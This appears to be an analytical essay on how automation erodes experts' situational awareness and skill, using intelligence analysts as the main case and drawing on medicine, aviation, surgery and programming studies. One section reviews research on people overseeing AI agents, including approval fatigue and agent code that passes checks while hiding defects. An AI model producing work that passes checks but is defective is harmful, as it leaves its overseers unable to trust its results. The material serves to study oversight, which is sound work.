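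Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) objected that much of the evidence came from simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the automation in the simulator was unsuitable for the test, and that the study did not measure routine performance, measured awareness inappropriately, and may have had too few participants to detect the effect. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support.

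The reply is right that such a study can't rule out the effect, but its objections don't show that the effect occurs in a real control room. The 18 experiments establish a trade-off on average under controlled conditions, and the simulator study gives a reason not to assume that the trade-off is as large for professionals in a rich environment. Nuclear operators have colleagues, procedures and many instruments that keep working whatever the automation does. An intelligence analyst has colleagues too, but she relies on the messages for information, and the software discards most of them.

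### Six months of flagged messages

Suppose an analyst follows one military unit, whose radio stations send 300 messages a day, and the triage software flags six of them for her to read. In six months, or about 125 working days, she reads 750 of the unit's 37,500 messages, or 2%. Then the unit changes its frequencies and the call signs that identify its stations, and the software stops recognising the unit and flagging its messages.

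She will probably notice the silence quickly. If flags arrive independently at an average of six a day, an empty day occurs by chance about once in 400 days. For a unit that averages only one flag a day, she would have to wait three days before the chance of a silence that long fell to 5%. If she followed forty such units, at any given time about two would have been silent for three days by chance. Real messages come in bursts, so she would see even more false alarms.

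She knows that something has changed, but not what. The unit may have imposed radio silence before an attack, gone on leave, moved out of range or changed its call signs, or the software may have broken. She could tell some of these apart if she knew the unit's routine. Suppose that at six every morning one station reports how many men are present, and the supply depot answers within ten minutes. If the same exchange appears at six the next day between two unfamiliar call signs, the unit has probably switched to new ones. But in six months the software never flagged a headcount, so she doesn't know about the exchange.

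The flagged messages have also given her a distorted idea of what is normal. Suppose the unit makes about ten fuel requests a day, and the software flags only the one that mentions launchers. When she first opens the full traffic and finds twelve requests that day, she may think they have increased twelvefold. An analyst who had been reading all the traffic would know that twelve is close to normal.

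If the agency has kept the discarded messages, she can learn the routine by reading them. The table shows how long this would take at a minute per message.

| What she reads from before the change | Messages | Time | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete day | 300 | 5 hours | The order of a day's events |
| A random tenth of four weeks | 840 | 14 hours | How common each kind of message is |
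| Two complete weeks | 4,200 | 70 hours | Weekly routines, each seen twice |
| Four complete weeks | 8,400 | 140 hours | Weekly routines, each seen four times |

Reading the complete day and the random tenth takes 19 hours, or about two and a half working days. That gives her a rough idea of the routine before the change, and she then has to find the unit again. If 3,000 messages a day come from the same region, she can read 480 of them, and about 48 of those will belong to the unit under call signs she doesn't know. She may need several more days to be confident. If the agency deleted the discards, she can't make up the time by reading faster, because it takes two weeks to see a weekly event twice.

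These estimates assume that she works alone from messages. One satellite photograph of the launchers in their usual shed could show within minutes that they hadn't moved, but it wouldn't restore her understanding of the message traffic.

She may want to search the stored messages by keyword instead of reading them in order. Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) studied this way of working in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*. Ten professional intelligence analysts had limited time to explain the 1996 failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket, a subject outside their usual work, using a database of about 2,000 documents. They narrowed the documents by keyword, read a small part of what remained and based their accounts on a few of them. They missed some of the most informative documents, and some analysts repeated wrong or outdated claims, including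 some that other documents in the database corrected. Those who avoided such errors tended to spend longer and read more of the best documents.

No triage software had filtered these documents, so analysts evidently develop gaps through their own selective reading as well. But people who choose their own keywords can change them when the results look odd. The software's criteria may stay the same for months, leaving the same parts of the traffic unread every day. Keywords are also a poor way to find a unit that has just changed its call signs, because a search for the old ones will return only old messages.

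### People who oversee AI agents

Analysts may lose track of an AI agent's work much faster, because an agent can carry out dozens of steps while they do something else. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents generate plans, intermediate results and exchanges with other software faster than people can review them. People who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper cites a study of experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The paper reports no new experiment and draws partly on workers' accounts of their own habits, so it gives good reasons to expect the problem but does not measure how large it is.

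In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured some of this unfamiliarity in 36 people, mostly intermediate programmers, who each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. Although the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions, participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

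Most of them had done some checking. In 29 of the 43 failures, they had relied on the required check alone or added only generic tests, such as running the supplied example again. In another five they tested for the wrong problem, in five they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't notice, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. A test with a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to consider how charges and refunds interact, as anyone writing the code would have had to.

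This resembles the loss of comprehension in the navigation experiment more than the analyst's missing messages, because participants could see the requirements and all the code. But no group wrote the code by hand, so the study can't show that participants missed the defects because they had delegated the work. Programming knowledge seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

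Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. They also showed participants their results halfway through. In the second half, the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while confidence hardly changed. Feedback may have helped, but participants also had more practice by then, and one said the results had made him suspect a trap.

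These were small programs that a person could read in minutes. The CIA's deputy director expects officers to be managing several agents within a decade. An analyst doing this would have much more to catch up on if one of the agents failed after a day's work.

### What it costs to stay current

An agency can leave part of the job with the analyst. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a simulated flight task in which software handled only the targeting. Under full automation, the software found and identified the target and released the weapon, while under partial automation the pilot controlled the release. People responded faster to a separate monitoring task under partial automation, which suggests that they stayed more engaged, though response time is only an indirect sign of awareness. Analysts may also start giving final approval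 out of habit if they have to do it often enough. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate points of friction, but an agency would have to use them sparingly so that responding to them doesn't become a habit too.

In triage, partial automation could mean that the software marks the important messages but leaves them among the others, so the analyst also sees the fuel requests and the morning headcount. Reading one unit's messages this way takes five hours a day. In that time she could read 300 items from the agency's flagged queue and find about 27 important ones, so few units justify the time.

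Scheduled reading of unfiltered material takes less time. If the analyst reads everything the unit sends in one hour of each day, and picks a different hour the next day, she reads about 12 or 13 messages a day and covers the whole clock in 24 days. Consecutive messages would show her who answers whom, which isolated ones cannot. The random sample of discards that an agency might use to estimate recall would not replace this reading, because 480 discards drawn from all 99,000 would include only one or two from this unit. At the usual rate, the time she spends on the daily reading would make her miss about one important item in the flagged queue. Reading ten units this way would take two hours a day, and she would miss about eleven. The benefit is less certain than these losses, because the evidence that a spell of manual work improves later monitoring comes from people who returned to a flight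 task for ten minutes, not from analysts.

A daily summary of changes would take her only a few minutes to read. It could list how many messages came from each region, which stations had stopped sending and which were new. In the worked case, it might show that the unit's stations had stopped sending, that about as many new ones had started, and that the region's message total was still about 3,000. She could then guess, before reading any messages, that the unit had changed its call signs.

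The summary might depend on the software that has failed. Bainbridge discusses a similar problem in plants, where operators used to computer displays may be in trouble if the displays disappear in an emergency. She favours a suggestion to wire the main readings directly to the instruments and use the computer for finer detail. An agency could likewise count messages at the point of collection, before the triage software scores them, but it would have to build and maintain a second system. Reading a summary is also passive. An analyst might learn more if she first wrote down what she expected, as in Endsley's freeze tests, but this would take a few more minutes for each unit, and she would probably resent it on most days.

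Handover time before a take-over is the remedy closest to what the plant operators did. A quarter of an hour may be enough when a colleague has been running the process and can describe it. Air traffic controllers brief whoever relieves them, and Endsley and Rodgers cite an analysis that found deficient briefings in only 3% of controllers' errors. But when triage software has handled the intelligence traffic for six months, nobody knows the current situation well enough to brief the analyst, and she needs about as much reading as the 19 hours in the worked case. The agency can give her those hours before planned maintenance if someone else covers her other work. After a sudden failure, it has to either delay her start while she reads or let her start uninformed.

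Bainbridge suggests that operators can sometimes "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic. An agency could do the same with a short list of stations to read first if the software stops, and a drill a few times a year. This takes little effort, but the list can go out of date. If the unit changes its call signs in June and the list dates from January, the analyst will spend her first hour listening for call signs that are no longer in use.

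## Loss of skill among experienced analysts

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. It lowers an analyst's unaided skill, which is what she can do when the software is missing or wrong. She can catch up on a unit's movements in a few days of reading, but she may then judge them less well than she did before the software arrived. "Deskilling" is a looser term that some writers use for skill decay and others for changing a job so that it needs less skill, which need not harm anyone's judgment. Skill decay does not apply to analysts who never learned the skill, and their training is a separate question.

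### What analysts stop practising

Skills decay separately, so the danger depends on which ones the software leaves unused. An analyst who sorts raw traffic learns what is normal for a particular target, such as when a unit reports its headcount, and also develops a general ability to find the routine in unfamiliar traffic. She also decides which places, dates and words to search for and when to change them. Triage software takes over much of this work because it reads the ordinary traffic and applies its own criteria.

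Software that drafts assessments can also erode an analyst's skill at weighing sources and developing rival explanations. If three reports agree that a missile launcher has moved, she has to ask whether each source could have seen it, whether any has a reason to lie, and whether all three are repeating one rumour. She also has to consider why it moved, whether for an exercise, repairs or an attack, and look for evidence that fits only one of these explanations. If the software has already weighed the sources and chosen an explanation, she can approve its draft without practising either skill.

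Triage software gives analysts more practice at some skills. They see important items far more often in the flagged queue than they would in raw traffic, so they ought to get better at recognising them, at least the kinds that the software flags.

### Pilots and other people out of practice

Arthur and others (1998) combined many studies of skill retention. They found that skills fade with disuse, and that people lose cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). Casner and others (2014) found a similar pattern in simulator tests of airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation. The pilots had kept their hand-flying skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires.

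A likely reason is that the aircraft's movements prompt a pilot to use his manual skills. If the nose drops, he sees it, pulls back and sees at once whether he pulled enough. Little in the cockpit prompts him to work out what he should be doing in ten minutes. Bainbridge's point about memory also applies, since people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Losing a cognitive skill is also harder to notice. A pilot can feel a rough landing, but an analyst who now considers two explanations instead of four may feel as thorough as before.

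This is discouraging for intelligence work, which is almost entirely cognitive. But the meta-analysis covers skills that people had stopped using, so its results apply most directly to tasks an analyst no longer does at all. An analyst with triage software still reads and judges items every day.

Two other studies that Gan and Gan cite suggest that long experience gives limited protection against skill loss. Ebbatson and others (2010) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that manual handling was related to recent flying experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school. Both studies were observational, so some pilots may have flown by hand more often because they were already good at it. Even so, an agency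 shouldn't assume that veteran analysts will keep a skill they no longer practice.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The closest thing to a before-and-after test of experts using detection software comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

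The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from about three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after it arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it.

| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
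| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The doctors did not find advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, any less often. This is only mildly reassuring, because they found fewer than 50 in each period and the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about half to a rise of about half.

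### Skill, habit or different patients?

An observational study can't establish that AI caused the fall, partly because the patients might have changed too. Men and older people have more adenomas, and the later group contained more men (45% against 38%) but was slightly younger (a median age of 59 against 62). Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 27% lower after AI was introduced, and 31% lower when they adjusted for sex and age, so these differences don't explain the fall. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the study couldn't fully adjust for differences in why patients were examined.

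The study also compares autumn with winter, and it has no group of doctors who never received the software. If detection fell that winter for some unrelated reason, the researchers would have seen the same result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings.

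In an interview with The Hospitalist, the researchers said that detection fell among most of the doctors, and fell further in centres that had started with higher rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible to losing skill. The larger fall in those centres could also be partly chance, because a centre with an unusually high detection rate in one three-month period will tend to have a lower one in the next, even without new software.

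Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors' skills may not have decayed, because they had hardly stopped practising. In the later period they did 648 examinations without AI and 734 with it, so nearly half of their work was unaided. People with decades of experience seem unlikely to lose a skill within three months while still using it that often. A change of habit is more plausible. An earlier experiment by Troya and others found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking growths. A doctor who has learned to wait for the marks may search less actively when working without AI. The distinction matters to an agency because a reminder might correct a habit, while a lost skill needs retraining.

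In a later reply to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and two of his co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating". They also pointed out a problem for trials of AI. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial that compares their performance with and without AI will exaggerate what AI adds. In a meta-analysis of 20 trials, the average gain was 8.1 percentage points. If unaided detection in those trials had also dropped by six points, the gain over the doctors' original performance would be only about two. An agency could make the same mistake if it waited until after installing triage software to compare analysts working with and without it.

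*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that evidence of this kind doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The review relies on the Polish study for evidence on unaided performance after exposure to AI, and leaves out a Norwegian trial that points the other way.

### No lasting loss in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

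| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly from start to end. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

This is weaker evidence against skill loss than it appears. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it, in which case removing it would have little effect on them. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed any decline in finding them. The result for experienced doctors is also imprecise. After adjustment, it is compatible with either a fall of about five points or a rise of about two.

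The two studies also measured different things. The doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reconcile the results, but neither study followed the same doctors from a decline to a recovery. Even a temporary decline would matter to an intelligence agency, which needs its analysts most in the first week after its software fails. The Norwegian figures would barely show a dip that short, because they average each doctor's last phase, which for most of the experienced doctors meant 100 or more examinations.

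Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others (2026), in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. The best doctors even improved faster. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

Together, these studies make it plausible that experts perform somewhat worse without AI during periods when they use it regularly. They give little support to the idea that AI permanently damages an experienced person's skill.

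### Do these findings apply to analysts?

Some features of intelligence work could make the loss larger. A doctor who uses AI still sees the whole video, with marks added, while triage software hides 99% of the items from an analyst. The Polish doctors also worked without AI on many days, which gave them practice that analysts don't get if their software is always on.

Other features of analysts' work could make the loss of skill smaller. A doctor has to look at the right part of a moving picture at the right moment, so one who looks less carefully immediately misses things. An analyst reading an intercepted message can take her time and reread it. If the Polish result is explained by a change in how people look at the screen, it is more relevant to analysts who watch drone video than to those who read messages.

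The studies also measure detection, and skill at weighing sources or building rival explanations may not decay in the same way. Those skills are closer to a doctor's diagnosis of a puzzling case. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of AI in open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial measured whether AI helped the doctors and did not test how well they would diagnose after a year of using it.

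Gan and Gan name medicine and aviation as the two professions in which researchers have observed people getting worse at working unaided when they routinely use automation. Intelligence analysis is not on that list, so the claim that software is eroding analysts' skill rests on analogy and practitioners' arguments rather than a test of analysts before and after they began using it.

An agency could run such a test by showing analysts archived items whose importance later became clear, with the software's scores hidden, and repeating this with new items of equal difficulty after a year of using the software. Analysts who had not yet received the software would take the same tests, to provide the comparison that the Polish study lacked. If analysts recognised 80% of the important items at first, the agency would need about 770 important items in each round to have a four-in-five chance of detecting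 a fall of six percentage points. Twenty analysts could cover these with about 40 each, but the comparison group and the unimportant items mixed in with the important ones would add to the total.

When analysts take over from the software, knowing where to look may matter more than recognising important items. Suppose two analysts can read 960 items on the day the software fails, and they know the traffic well enough to pick sources in which 1% of items are important. If they recognise 95% of those, they find about nine. If their recognition drops by a fifth, they find about seven. But if they no longer know where to look and choose items at random, they find about one, even if they still recognise 95% of the important items they read. A test in which analysts only judged items given to them would not detect this loss.

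### What practitioners argue

Two essays published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence bear on the problem, though both offer arguments rather than measurements. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, writes that digital platforms can gradually make "deeper understanding and epistemic restraint harder to sustain". By epistemic restraint he presumably means not concluding more than the evidence supports. He blames platforms that reward speed and legibility, and says nobody intended this effect.

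An analyst in this position might still know how to withhold judgment but have less reason to do it. If managers value quick, clear answers, she learns to give them. She would then withhold judgment less often even if the software never did any of her thinking, and switching the software off would not restore the habit.

Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely cause immediate errors. If he is right, an agency can't rely on mistakes to detect that its analysts' judgment is getting worse. But his claim is also hard to refute, because we would expect a year without obvious mistakes whether or not judgment was getting worse. One way to find out would be to test analysts without the software.

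*ai and expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, treats intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers can't attend a foreign government's meetings or look at its missiles, so they hand over their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. On this view, there is nothing new or shameful in relying on someone else's skill. But a president can safely be unable to read a satellite photograph only because someone he relies on can, and it is less clear who that would be if analysts lost the skill too.

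Practitioners disagree about how AI affects the habit of considering rival explanations. Pfaff warns that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which analysts may give too much weight because they sound authoritative. The Cipher Brief's article on the intelligence cycle argues more hopefully that well-designed AI tools let analysts carry out and record steps that a finished report usually leaves out, such as considering alternative hypotheses and weighing source bias. Both could be right, because a tool that suggests six explanations gives an analyst practice in choosing among explanations but not in thinking of them. She would keep more of the skill if she wrote down her own explanations before seeing the tool's.

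Mitchell and colleagues make the broadest claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of the evidence they cite is only loosely related to skill decay, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models. Those findings don't establish that the same people would later write or reason worse on their own.

### Which skills can an agency let go?

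Losing a skill is not always harmful. Van de Sande and colleagues describe what happened in Poland as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor who no longer examines every frame for growths might do better at exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

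The argument is sound in principle, but the claim that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening goes too far. The study measured a fall in detection and did not test whether the doctors had become better at anything else. The comparisons with calculators and autopilots don't help the argument much either. A calculator's mistakes are rare and easy to check on another calculator, whereas triage software can miss items without any sign of error, and a different model may miss the same ones. Autopilots are among the best-documented causes of skill loss.

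Analysts have also accumulated practices that may not be worth protecting. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that the formal standards agencies adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". An agency might stop requiring a form about rival explanations without its analysts losing the skill of thinking of them.

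A reasonable test is whether people still need the skill to supervise the software or to take over from it. The table applies this test to some examples.

| Skill | Needed to supervise? | Needed to take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Laying out a report in house style | No | No |
| Typing up recorded calls | Only for spot checks | If the transcription software fails |
| Translating intercepted messages | Yes, to check translations | Yes |
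| Recognising what is normal | Yes, to notice what the software has stopped flagging | Yes |
| Framing a search | Yes, to look for missed items | Yes, to choose what to read |
| Weighing sources | Yes, to check drafts | Yes |
| Building rival explanations | Yes, to tell a fault from a quiet day | Yes |

The test applies to the agency as a whole. An agency needs some people who can check a translation from Korean, but most of its analysts can do without that skill. How long the agency can wait for help determines how many people need each skill and how much practice they need to keep it. These needs also change with the software. If a transcription program improves until its rare errors no longer affect any assessment, the agency can do without analysts who are skilled at typing up calls, just as it can do without analysts who know house style.

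A harder case is a dull task that maintains a useful skill. Suppose an analyst has counted the vehicles at an airfield every morning for five years. Software can do this faster and probably more accurately. But counting made her look at the airfield every morning, which is how she knew that the fuel trucks never park on the north side. Before automating the task, the agency should find out what else she learned from it and whether she could learn that in less time, perhaps by looking at the whole image once a week.

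## How new analysts learn when software does the entry-level work

An analyst who counted the vehicles at an airfield for five years still knows a lot about it after software takes over the count. An analyst hired a year later never gains that knowledge. Bainbridge raised the same concern about automated plants, which were still "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

An agency may take years to notice the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of its analysts leave each year, and that new hires who have only worked with triage software replace them. After ten years, 54% of the staff will still have learned the work by hand, and after twenty years, 29%. If the software fails in the fifth year and the staff cope well, the agency will learn little about how their successors would cope.

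### What junior work taught

New imagery analysts have traditionally done the tedious jobs. In *How AI Is Reshaping GEOINT Career Pathways*, Bacastow (2026) lists geocoding (attaching map coordinates to records), data cleaning and reviewing imagery. He argues that newcomers learned their trade through these tasks, which gave them room to make mistakes. An employer once told him that his Penn State students were well educated, but that the company couldn't use them until they had learned to function in the real world. Software now does more and more of this work, and Bacastow fears that the profession will lose its entry-level jobs. His article is an opinion piece and contains no data on what recruits have stopped learning.

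These tasks probably differ in how much they teach. Correcting misspelt place names shows a recruit which sources are careless, but she could learn that in a few weeks. Reviewing imagery teaches her what ordinary airfields, ports and barracks look like, which takes much longer to learn. If she spends half of each working day on it, at a minute an image, she sees about 30,000 images in six months.

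The old apprenticeship also gave new analysts corrections. If an analyst called a fuel truck a missile carrier, a colleague at the next desk could correct her within minutes. She seldom heard whether the truck mattered, so the apprenticeship taught people to identify things much better than it taught them to judge their significance.

Junior analysts learned judgment mainly by writing drafts that their seniors questioned. Petersen (2005), in *Making the Analytic Review Process Work*, drew on more than 30 years of experience to recommend three levels of review. The drafter's supervisor, who usually knows the subject best, checks the facts, sources and reasoning. For example, if a source said that a country was trying to acquire a technology, the supervisor has to catch a draft that says the country has acquired it. A middle manager asks whether the piece poses the right questions and what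 information is missing. A senior officer with no special knowledge of the subject then asks whether the intended reader would find it convincing. When an analyst writes that evidence "suggests" something, Petersen first asks what else it might suggest.

Petersen wanted better reports and did not discuss training. But he wanted review to be a dialogue in which reviewers explain their concerns and analysts can answer with evidence. A junior analyst who goes through fifty of these reviews probably starts asking the reviewers' questions herself.

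A new analyst learns less from a reviewer's comments if software wrote her draft. When the reviewer asks why she rejected another explanation, she can't answer because she never considered it. She can pass the objection to the software and come back with a better draft. The agency then gets a sound report, but nobody has examined her reasoning. She may also take fewer half-formed questions to a senior colleague if the software answers them immediately.

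### Trainees beside a surgical robot

Surgeons ran into a similar problem before analysts did. *Shadow Learning* (2018), by the management researcher Matt Beane, compared robotic with traditional surgery over two years at five hospitals and used interviews to study training at 13 more. In traditional open surgery, trainees learned well by doing a growing share of each operation. Robotic surgery greatly limited their part because a surgeon at the robot's controls needs less help. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice".

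A small minority of surgical trainees learned anyway, by bending or breaking the rules. In a talk transcribed on Amara, Beane says that they took up robotic surgery while still in medical school, to the detriment of their general education. They also spent hundreds of extra hours with simulators and recordings. He thinks it was perhaps most important that they found ways to struggle through live operations with little supervision.

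Junior analysts have fewer chances than trainee surgeons to practise on their own, because they can't take intercepted messages home. But hospitals keep beginners away from difficult operations partly because a mistake can injure someone, whereas misjudging an archived message harms nobody. An agency can therefore openly provide the practice that these surgeons had to find for themselves.

The robot also differs from triage software because the senior surgeon keeps operating and only the trainee loses practice. A closer parallel in intelligence work is a senior analyst who asks an AI agent for a chronology she would once have asked a junior to compile. Something like this happened at an investment bank, according to an article by Beane that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted. Callen Anthony, a researcher at New York University, found that junior analysts there had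 less and less contact with senior partners, who were interpreting company valuations that algorithms had helped produce.

New technology can also turn juniors into teachers. Beane and Anthony (2024), in *Inverted Apprenticeship*, studied how senior surgeons and bankers learned new tools from the juniors they were supposed to train. In most of the arrangements they observed, the juniors' learning suffered. UC Santa Barbara's *Inverted apprenticeships* describes senior bankers who acted as if little had changed and used their status to get discreet lessons from juniors. The senior bankers gained only a superficial understanding of the tools, and the juniors lost time.

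In a rarer arrangement that helped both sides, some seniors openly explored the technology with their juniors, then used their experience to write templates and annotated guides that made it easier to use. They did this when they thought technical skill would raise their standing among their peers. Because this evidence comes from close observation of only two professions, we can use it to explain how such arrangements arise but not to estimate how common they are elsewhere.

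The CIA's plan to give analysts AI "coworkers" could produce either arrangement. A recruit who is quick with the software might spend her first year writing instructions for it on behalf of senior colleagues. She would be useful and well liked, but she might end the year still not knowing how to evaluate a source.

### An economic model of apprenticeship

Juniors can also learn less because they end up working for less capable people. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, built a mathematical model in which this happens even though every junior keeps a job. Everyone in the model lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. An expert runs one project, which consists of *N* routine tasks. Machines do *I* of these and novices do the rest, so each project needs *N* − *I* novices. An expert with skill *q* produces

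output = *q* × *m*ᴵ × *h*ᴺ⁻ᴵ

where *m* is the productivity of machines on routine tasks and *h* is the lower productivity of novices. A novice who works beside an expert has that expert's skill in the next period.

The model has as many experts as novices, and each project needs *N* − *I* novices, which is more than one. So only the best experts, a share of 1/(*N* − *I*), can find enough novices to run a project, and the others produce nothing. Everyone in the next generation has learned from these best experts, so skill rises. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (*N* − *I*)ᶿ each period, where θ is larger if the very best experts are much more skilled than the rest.

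In Ide's numerical example, when machines become able to do more of the tasks, a project needs 1.2 novices instead of 1.7. The share of experts who run projects rises from 59% to 83%, so some novices learn from weaker experts. Output jumps at once because machines do the tasks better and more experts are producing, but growth falls from about 30% a period to about 10%. In the table, starting output without the extra automation is set to 1.

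| Periods after the change | Output without extra automation | Output with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 2.89 | 2.42 |

The discount rate in the example suits ten-year periods, so the loss would appear after about three decades. Ide chose the numbers as an illustration, so that date is not a forecast.

In this model, experts automate entry-level work because they gain now, while later generations bear most of the loss. A novice would pay to keep her place with a top expert, but she has no savings, and her wage can't fall below zero. She can't borrow either, because a lender can't verify or repossess what she learns.

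Ide also identifies cases in which automation does no harm. If machines save an expert enough supervision time, he can run more projects and take on more novices than before, which speeds up growth. Automating tasks that teach nothing does not reduce learning, and correcting misspelt place names may be close to such a task. Experts with fewer novices might also teach each one better.

An agency could avoid the model's central problem more easily than a market could, because it can assign recruits to its best analysts without needing the recruits to pay for the training. But managers' performance reviews depend on this year's reports, so whether an agency does this depends on how much its managers care about what the recruits will know in twenty years.

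Ide's model probably understates the more obvious worry for analysts, which is that automation may deprive novices of hands-on practice. The model assumes that novices absorb an expert's skill by working beside him, whichever routine tasks they still have. Ide accepts that automation may also reduce practice, but his result doesn't depend on it.

### Learning a programming library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what people learn when an assistant can do the practice task for them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks, with written instructions and web search. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding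 concepts.

The programmers with the assistant scored about 50% on the quiz and those without it about 65%, a difference of 4.15 points out of 27. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill most relevant to supervising software. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without the assistant learned this skill by getting stuck. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the other group, and had to fix them without its help.

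Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
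| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, slightly more than people without the assistant, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well anyway. Retyping the assistant's code brought no noticeable benefit over pasting it, so an agency would probably gain little by making trainees copy out a machine's assessment.

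More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, so the experiment is more about experienced people learning something new than about beginners entering a profession. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, acknowledges that such a quiz may not predict long-term skill. Anthropic sells AI coding tools and had no obvious interest in finding that they impair learning, which makes the result a little more credible.

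Other trials have produced both gains and losses. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* describes one by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations of concepts, and most of it remained a week later. In trials with 1,222 people, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

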